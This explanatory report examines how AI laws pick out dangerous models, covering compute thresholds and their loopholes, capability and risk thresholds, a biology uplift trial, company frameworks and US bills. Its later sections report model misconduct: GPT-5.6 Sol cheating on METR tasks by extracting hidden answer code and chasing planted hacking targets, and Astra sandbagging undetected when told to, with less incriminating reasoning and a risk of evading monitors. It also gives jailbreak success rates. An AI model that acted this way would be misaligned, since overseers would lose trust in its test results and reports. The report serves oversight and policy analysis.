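The 10^26 figure became prominent in October 2023, when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. The order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above that level, how they protected the model's weights, and what their safety tests had found. It was aimed at future models, and by July 2024 no company had officially reported one above the threshold. The figure remained in use after President Trump revoked the order.

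The order's separate threshold for biology models, 10^23 operations, was short-lived and had problems. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than earlier models. She also notes that developers could easily avoid it by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data, so that only the general threshold applied.

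Hooker complains that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 instead of some other number. Heim and Koessler offer a partial justification. When they wrote, the EU's threshold of 10^25 covered the best existing models, while the American threshold of 10^26 covered only models larger than any that existed, whose abilities were hardest to predict. These are sensible reasons for regulators to examine models of roughly these sizes, but they don't show that a model becomes dangerous at either number.

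### Better algorithms

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates, from research published by mid-2025, that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of between two and six every year. How long a threshold stays useful depends heavily on the rate. If an ability takes 10^26 operations in December 2026, it would take 10^25 by early 2028 at the fastest rate and by spring 2030 at the slowest. After that, a developer could produce the ability without crossing even the EU's threshold.

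Hooker's essay, the best-known critique of compute thresholds, gives many examples of small models outperforming large ones. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in about two years. She also notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters.

But these examples compare parameter counts, while the laws use training operations. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Falcon 180B was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 operations. Llama-3 8B, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of the compute. The measure still fails here, but by much less than the parameter counts suggest.

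Hooker led a research lab at Cohere, which develops language models and has published its own primer on the limits of thresholds. The company has an obvious interest in the subject, but anyone can check her examples. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of a first filter. They also expect algorithms to improve gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

Better algorithms help large developers too. Training compute for the leading models has been growing four- or fivefold a year, so a compute threshold can still identify those models for some time. But as algorithms improve, it will miss more and more of the other models that have a particular dangerous capability.

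### Models that inherit their abilities

A developer can also build on an existing model. For example, a company could have the 405-billion-parameter model in the table write a trillion tokens of worked answers, then include them in the training data of a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, as before. Writing the answers takes two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23. The total is about 7.1 × 10^24, still below the EU's threshold, although the larger model's own training compute was well above it.

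*Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, gives a similar example in which the student is nearly as capable as its teacher. It adds that the strategy may not work in the EU, because the act also allows officials to classify models using benchmarks and other technical tools. To do that, officials would have to test a model that hadn't crossed the compute threshold.

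Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos study such gaps in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The techniques they examine include fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components from other models, and model expansion. In model expansion, a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training it, so the new run can be fairly short. They still regard thresholds as a simple, if imprecise, way to pick out models for closer attention.

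Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites research estimating that inexpensive techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Even a fivefold gain would make the 70-billion-parameter model perform like one trained with about 3 × 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler suggest allowing for this by setting the threshold at about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. They doubt that such techniques will let a model skip several generations, partly because some of them work better on larger models.

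A developer might also stay below a compute threshold by dividing the training among several models. Toner and Fist, writing about a series of expert workshops, compare compute thresholds with the American rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large sums into smaller ones. A company could train five specialised models with 9 × 10^24 operations each and send each question to the right one. Training them would take 4.5 × 10^25 operations in total, but no single model would cross the EU's threshold. Hooker points out that the laws don't make clear how to count the compute used for such a system.

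### Computing power used after training

Inference compute, the computing power a model uses when it runs, can also make a model more capable without further training. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model breaks into a certain kind of server on 5% of its attempts. If it tries 50 times and the attempts are independent, its chance of getting in at least once is 92%. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the 50 attempts would take 7 × 10^16 operations, about one 90-millionth of its training compute.

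Using inference compute to make many attempts at a task works well for hacking, because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has succeeded. It works much less well for designing a pathogen, because somebody would have to test each design in a laboratory. Models can also use inference compute to reason for longer before answering, which helps with a wider range of tasks.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that using more compute at inference could make a model below the training threshold as powerful as those above it. A model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more inference compute, but the paper reproduces a chart in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Counting inference towards the threshold would be difficult because the total would depend on how people used the model. The same weights could be below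 the threshold for one customer and above it for another. The paper suggests a second, lower training threshold as a possible solution, which might apply, for instance, to models that have learned to reason at length.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) argues that the laws should cover inference as well as training. In its hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one go takes only 10^24 if the model can try repeatedly or reason for longer. The paper also rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what models do when they run, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use.

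But by the paper's own account, the ratings hold only when the company running the model cooperates and its users aren't highly skilled attackers. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own machines, and they are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed on five. Rules on inference could be a good supplement to training thresholds for hosted models, but Ansari still wants the thresholds as an initial screen, and open-weight models are a strong reason to keep them.

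### Moving the threshold

The simplest fix is to update the threshold periodically, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. If the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. At the rates above, a threshold of 10^25 would fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 after three years at the slow rate, or 4.6 × 10^22 at the fast one. The fast rate would put the threshold below the training compute of even the smallest model in the table, although that model would be no more capable than when Meta released it.

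A falling threshold also covers more small developers, which Heim and Koessler recognise as a reason to raise it. Officials might raise it, too, if tests showed that models of a certain size were safe, or if hospitals and power companies became better at defending themselves. Cheaper processors let more people reach the threshold but don't make a model with a given amount of training compute any more dangerous, so Heim and Koessler think the AI Act may be wrong to give hardware efficiency as a reason for changing the threshold.

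"Effective compute" is meant to avoid these adjustments by counting the operations a model would have needed with older algorithms. If a new method halves the number of operations needed, each one counts double. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in law for now, because there is no agreed way to measure it and an outside check might expose a company's trade secrets.

The AI Act requires the Commission to update the compute threshold when necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among that year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission hadn't committed to a change, despite requests from experts and EU governments. Dozens more models were about to cross the threshold. A fixed date for each review would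 help, whoever has the power to change the threshold.

### Comparing models with the largest ones

The threshold could instead move automatically. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the training compute of the largest model. If that model used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. If the largest model's training compute then grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach 8 × 10^26 after two years.

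Whether a relative threshold is a good idea depends on what "frontier" means. Toner and Fist distinguish the cutting edge, which moves as the field advances, from all models above a certain level of risk. They favour the first meaning, because governments most need to know about models whose abilities nobody has seen before. A relative threshold identifies those models well and keeps the number covered manageable. But it would eventually exempt models that can help an amateur make a pathogen, so it works poorly for dangers that defences don't catch up with.

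Hooker proposes that regulators examine the top 5% to 10% of models each year, ranked by an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. She compares this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of median income and so rises with wages. Deciding which models to rank is difficult. The top 5% of 300 well-known models is 15, but the top 5% of the 2.3 million uploaded to Hugging Face is 115,000. Developers also need to know before training whether a rule will apply to them, so the regulator would have to convert the percentage into a numerical threshold and publish it each year.

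### Counting a model's ancestors

Distillation and reuse would be harder to exploit if a model's total included the training compute of every model that contributed to it. The student model in the example above would then have a total of about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's threshold. The company with five specialised models would gain nothing by building them all from one big model.

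Without exceptions, though, this rule would be absurd. If the leaf team fine-tuned the 405-billion-parameter model on its photographs, the 3.8 × 10^25 operations used to train that model would count towards the team's classifier, and the team would have to test it for systemic risk. Developers also may not know how much compute went into a model they build on, or that another model wrote some of the internet text they train on.

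A minimum for the new work would solve the first problem. If the ancestors counted only when the developer's own training run exceeded 10^24 operations, the student would still be over the threshold and the leaf team would be exempt. But someone who fine-tuned the large model to remove its refusals would also be exempt. No threshold on new compute can cover that person without also covering thousands of harmless projects, so the original developer has to deal with the danger before publishing the weights. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators fine-tune a model when they test it, to find out what it could do if others modified it.

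## Can dangerous models be recognised by what they can do?

A compute threshold only identifies which models to test. Testers then usually check whether a model has reached a capability threshold, which describes an ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a known pathogen, that calls for extra safety measures. Koessler and colleagues distinguish this from a risk threshold, which limits the chance of a particular harm. A risk threshold might forbid releasing a model if doing so would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000.

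Other industries already use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that stops a plane from flying on and landing safely shouldn't exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

A risk threshold is the better goal because models with the same abilities can differ greatly in how much harm they are likely to do. A model that finds flaws in web browsers is fairly safe if only 200 vetted security engineers can use it, and much less safe if anyone can download it.

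Estimating the chance of harm is much harder than testing a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people a year would try to use a model for a biological attack, and its developer's safeguards stop 45 of them. Even someone who completes the laboratory work has only one chance in 1,000 of getting everything else right, from buying the materials to avoiding the police. If the model raises each person's chance of completing the laboratory work by u, the yearly chance of an attack rises by about

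5 × u × 1/1,000.

To stay within the limit of one in 10,000, u can be at most 0.02, or two percentage points. Testers can at least try to measure whether a model helps beginners that much, so two points could serve as a capability threshold. But if 500 people would try instead of 50, the threshold falls to 0.2 points, and if only five would try, it rises to 20.

Nobody knows which estimate is right. Companies know their models, but governments hold most of the intelligence about attackers, and there are few past incidents to learn from. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different experts estimate separate steps of an attack, which would make it harder for anyone to manipulate the overall estimate.

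Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on capabilities. When they wrote in 2024, companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. A company that ignores likelihood may restrict a fairly safe model, or unknowingly accept far more risk from hacking than from biology. They also think regulators have the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears it.

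### A test from start to finish

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that shows how a thorough capability test works.

Testers first choose a threat, which in this trial was a beginner who builds a virus from its known genetic sequence with help from a chatbot. They then break the threat into tasks they can safely observe. Participants had to measure small amounts of liquid, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure genetic material. The virus was harmless and carried the gene for a glowing protein.

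Each task needs a pass mark, preferably one fixed before anyone sees the results. To pass the cell task, participants had to move their cells to fresh dishes three times, with at least 85% of the cells alive the second and third times. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which involved the cells, the DNA and the virus. The researchers registered the trial before it began, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which participants had used AI.

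An attacker will keep trying until a model gives its best answer, so testers have to draw out its best performance too. Hong and colleagues gave all participants in their trial four hours of training in using chatbots. The group with AI could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, but 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A company testing its own model could go further by fine-tuning it for the tasks or connecting it to specialist software.

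Testers also have to find out what people can do without the model. In one study, researchers randomly assigned 77 of 153 participants to use AI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups had a stocked laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks.

The last step is to decide whether the models are above or below the threshold, here an invented limit of two percentage points. The study is too small to tell. The group using the models did slightly worse, but with so few successes, the margin of error is about 7.5 points either way, so the models might have raised the completion rate by six points. Measuring the effect to within two points would take about 1,100 people in each group.

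### What the trial shows about later models

The trial's secondary results showed more signs that AI helped. In the cell task, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without it, and they did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

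The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference, but the trial as a whole is fairly good evidence that chatbots in mid-2025 couldn't give most beginners the skills of a virologist.

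The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The chatbots often got DNA sequences and laboratory supplies wrong, which held people back in the DNA task. A better model could remove that obstacle, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology tools that already make fewer such errors. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because beginners learn to handle cells by watching somebody do it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and someone would have to repeat the trial with a current model to see how much has changed.

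The best models of 2025 outperformed experts on written biology tests, but in the trial they gave beginners only modest help with lab work. A company that relied only on written tests, which are cheaper to run than a trial, could have overestimated the danger.

### Compared with what?

The difference between the two groups in the trial is a small-scale measure of marginal risk. Koessler and colleagues think that when AI worsens an existing danger, risk thresholds should usually refer to marginal risk, with the increase expressed in absolute terms. Making success 1.4 times as likely matters far more if one amateur in a hundred would have succeeded anyway than if one in a million would have.

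The baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds is often unclear, because "without the model" could mean without any AI or only without this particular model. Suppose each new model raises an amateur's chance of making a pathogen by a fifth compared with the model before it. No single release looks alarming, but after ten of them the chance is about six times what it was.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, avoids this in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline ignores what rivals have released since. If a rival has already published a model that gives the same help, holding back a second one prevents very little harm. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system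 without comparable safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but Koessler and colleagues worry that every company might behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

A regulator could ask for both comparisons. Comparing a model with the tools of 2021 indicates how much danger AI has added overall, and so how much to spend on defences. Comparing it with models anyone can download today indicates how much harm would be prevented by not releasing it.

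### The thresholds companies use

OpenAI has two levels for each of three kinds of danger. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2.

| Company and area | Lower level | Upper level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, hacking | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
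| OpenAI, biology and chemistry | High: gives beginners meaningful help in making a known threat | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat through connected equipment without human help |
| OpenAI, AI research | High: helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career assistant | Critical: fully automates AI research |
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | CB-2: significantly helps skilled groups make new and more destructive weapons |

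OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches its High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, and its policy is to halt development until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI set these levels with disasters in mind that cause thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could therefore stay below all of them and still pose a catastrophic risk as recent US bills define it.

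In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level of hacking ability for its next model, GPT-6 Astra. By September 1 it had decided that Astra met the definition. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because it might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. These flaws had become public only between June and August. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws. In further tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and built working attacks on both.

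The definition of Critical requires Astra to be able to do this in "many" critical systems, and OpenAI described only a few in detail. Treating that as enough was cautious and probably right. But if a law used the same wording, a company could use the same results to argue that its model fell short, and so avoid the duties. A law would need to name the kinds of system and say how many a model must be able to break into.

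OpenAI released Astra two days later. Its policy allows it to release a Critical model once safeguards have reduced the risk enough. The company initially limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

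In tests using requests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker who made 20 such requests, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would have an 83% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once. Much of the remaining risk therefore depends on OpenAI's other defences, such as software that flags suspicious requests, and a test of Astra's hacking ability can't measure those.

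### One model, three scores

A single scoring choice can also move a model across a threshold. In June 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains this as the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. The model would therefore have been below a legal threshold of 40 hours under METR's usual method, but above it under the other two.

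The best way to score cheating depends on the purpose of the test. An employer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that finds the answer key. Someone worried about computer break-ins should treat finding a hidden answer key as a sign of danger, since it can take some of the same skills as a break-in. But no scoring rule can show how long a project the model could have finished without cheating, so testers would have to fix the loopholes and run the tasks again to find out.

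METR considers none of the three figures robust. The range for the middle one was 13 to 11,400 hours. Part of the reason is that METR has few long tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI research, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion is plausible, but it depends on judgement and on the developer's own data.

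### What a test can miss

Developers can't test a model's capabilities until they have trained at least part of it. They can test unfinished versions, but a company may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars by the time it finds a problem. Testing can also cause harm, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

A model can also become more dangerous after the test if somebody connects it to better tools or removes its safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 of computing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and lapse when those no longer hold. For example, a finding that a model is safe without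 internet access would lapse once its developer gave it a web browser.

A model may behave differently if it notices that it is being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that when researchers told Astra to do badly on tests, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. That doesn't show that Astra does this unprompted. If a model did, OpenAI's policy would be to find a way to draw out the hidden ability or else assume the worst within a conservative estimate. The second option is safer, but it requires estimating an ability that nobody has seen.

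This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But METR had written in June that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, Astra set off about half as many serious warnings. The lower number supports the view that Astra is better behaved, but a model better at evading monitors would also set off fewer.

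Developers often test their own models, too, which Brundage and colleagues compare to companies "grading their own homework". At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, argues that the policy gives little detail on how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI can also change the policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was doing so after Astra came close to the Critical level. Testing by the developer still has some value, since OpenAI declared its own model Critical, which delayed a product.

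Current laws leave much of this to developers. California's law requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, but lets them choose their own capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with that law and the EU's code of practice.

Outside testers help if they have enough access and independence. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of this review, but it cautions the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for audits, and the best current practice reaches only the first. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more private information and rely less on what the company says. An auditor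 could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth.

### Comparing models with the best

Some definitions compare each model with the most advanced ones instead of listing dangerous abilities. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Taken literally, this excludes a new model that only equals the best existing one. Brundage and colleagues' looser definition covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. Maldonado notes that EU law also defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models.

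Like a relative compute threshold, such a definition keeps up with new models but eventually drops older ones that may still be dangerous. Astra will fall outside Brundage and colleagues' definition once better models have been available for more than a year, but it will still be as good at attacking browsers as it was in September 2026. The most capable model also isn't necessarily dangerous. It could be the best at mathematics, law and translation but too weak in virology to help anyone make a pathogen.

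A measure of general ability has the same weakness. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing they have adequate safeguards. They would base the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other tests. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes perplexity as a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in six has a perplexity of six, and a lower number means better prediction.

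Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's loss. Under the loss formula that Gundlach and colleagues use, a model trained with 10^25 operations would have a perplexity of about 6.3, and one trained with 10^26 about 6.0. A tenfold increase in compute therefore lowers perplexity by only about 4%, so companies would have to measure it very precisely and on the same text.

Dangerous models can't yet be easily recognised by what they can do. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It adds that outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. Two models could also have the same perplexity even if only one has learned to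 design a pathogen. Like training compute, perplexity might be useful for deciding when a company should stop and run more specific tests, but it can't replace those tests.

Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to define frontier models by the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk, and to update the definition as the technology changes. This would reflect the danger better than a ranking of models, but it would need a quicker and simpler measure alongside it, because the biology trial took 153 people and eight weeks, which is too much to repeat for every new model.

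## Should rules depend on who the developer is?

A company's size is quicker to check than a model's abilities, because it requires financial accounts rather than laboratory tests. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, that frontier rules should apply to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. In their example, the rules would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The leaf team would know from its spending that it was exempt, and wouldn't need to count computing operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier.

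### Why look at the company?

Some dangers come from the company as a whole rather than from any one model. A company might test its models carefully but fail to guard a secret training method, which a foreign government then steals and uses to build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its security systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a company with two models. One is a highly capable agent that lacks secret knowledge of how to make pathogens, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass a safety test alone, but together they could be dangerous.

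The break-in at Hugging Face supports this argument, because one OpenAI team's early warning never properly reached the managers who restarted the tests. A better test of the model wouldn't have helped those managers, but a rule about how the company handles internal warnings might have.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise many banks as whole institutions, because a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky. An AI company is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models, its safeguards and the tools it connects to them. A rule about each "new model" therefore has to define "new". A rule for the company can avoid this problem by requiring a report every few months on what its models can now do.

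A size test also avoids a bad incentive. If a company were regulated only when its own tests revealed a dangerous ability, it would have a reason not to run them.

Spending is also easier to measure and understand than training compute. Regulators who count operations have to decide, for example, whether to count part of a training run twice if the run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. Legislators with no technical training can understand a budget. Some spending is hard to classify, since a data centre may train models at night and serve customers by day, and a company close to the threshold could divide the cost so that it stays below. But a company that spends $5 billion a year on AI can't plausibly report less than $1 billion.

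Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law could combine a spending test with a compute threshold. Recent American laws and bills have mostly taken this approach, though several use a company's revenue instead of its spending.

### Five laws and bills

California's SB 53 set the pattern for New York and Illinois. According to Maldonado, who writes for the Center for Data Innovation, New York's RAISE Act originally set a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and also covered distilled models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, and Illinois' SB 315 matches it. Anthropic has shared its own draft bill with members of Congress. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes the duties the draft would impose and takes the test for who is covered from a policy framework Anthropic published in June.

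| Law or bill | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
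| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Frontier safety duties closely related to California's and New York's | Enacted |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers of a model above 10^26 operations with, over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Publish a framework and model reports; report incidents within 72 hours; undergo yearly audits and continuing outside verification | In a House committee |
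| Anthropic's draft | Developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion | Test models; publish safety plans and model reports; report incidents; undergo outside reviews; protect whistleblowers | Private draft |

It matters a lot whether a test joins revenue and spending with "and" or "or". Suppose investors give a new laboratory $6 billion. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends $2 billion a year on research, but it sells nothing. Under the state laws it would escape the heaviest duties because it has no revenue. It would also stay in the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act, because both higher tiers require revenue as well as spending. Anthropic's test and Ball and Ramakrishnan's would both cover it. Their approach seems better here. A revenue test is meant to spare struggling start-ups, but a company that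 spends $2 billion a year can afford an audit.

California's test can also cover companies that do little AI work, because it counts all of a company's revenue. A carmaker that trained one model above the threshold would have the same duties as OpenAI. Under the FRONTIER Act, the carmaker would stay in the lowest tier unless it also spent at least $1 billion on AI.

### What each tier owes

Under the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Whenever it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessment of catastrophic risk made under the company's safety framework. It must also report "critical safety incidents", including theft of a model's weights and loss of control,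 to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. If someone's life is in imminent danger, the company must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

The incident duty covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could have applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI recorded at least four weeks before telling Australia. But the bill requires a report to the US government, not to the victim. It also doesn't define "loss of control". Both problems would be easy to fix.

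A "large frontier developer" is a company that, counting its affiliates, has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Besides the duties above, it must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and report about every three months on catastrophic risks from its internal use of frontier models.

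A "very large frontier developer" is one that has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. It must also hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. The yearly auditor checks whether a company has followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. The verifier reports to the company and the government at least every six months. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the verifier then has seven days to say whether those fixes are adequate.

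Under the bill, a model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weak if the benefits are large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 5% chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $50 billion, so the model passes, even if a $10 million safeguard would halve the risk. The verifier should also have to check whether the company has left out any cheap precautions. The standard also requires a safety specialist to estimate a model's economic benefits, which is a very different job.

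A company that breaks the reporting or verification rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. By comparison, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the state's general law.

### What "capability-based" leaves out

The FRONTIER Act assigns developers to tiers based on training compute, revenue and spending. The sponsor's own announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), describes the tiers as based on a developer's size. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) incorrectly says that the act would set obligations according to what a system can do. Capability matters only once a company is covered. For instance, a large developer's framework must describe how it tests for dangerous abilities, but a company doesn't move up a tier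 if its models have them.

The Under Secretary could raise any of the thresholds but not lower them. She would have to review them at least every two years and take better algorithms into account, although better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold. At the 2.8-fold yearly improvement that Gundlach and colleagues assume, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 4.6 × 10^24 in three years. A company that used the smaller amount to train a model with that ability would have no obligations under the bill, and only Congress could change that.

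Money thresholds have the same problem, because cheaper chips add to the savings from better algorithms. Raising the thresholds might still be right if defences improve or if models of today's size prove safe. But an official who doesn't know whether the risk will rise or fall needs to be able to lower the thresholds as well as raise them.

### Emergency orders

The bill lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model by any frontier developer, including one with no revenue. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary judgement that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary normally warns the developer and gives it a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip both steps if there is no time. Courts can't review the provisional order until a final one replaces it, unless the developer claims that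 the law itself is unconstitutional.

An order also binds the company's affiliates and successors. By default, it covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so the company couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model into a smaller one. Violations can cost up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately break an order can go to prison for up to ten years.

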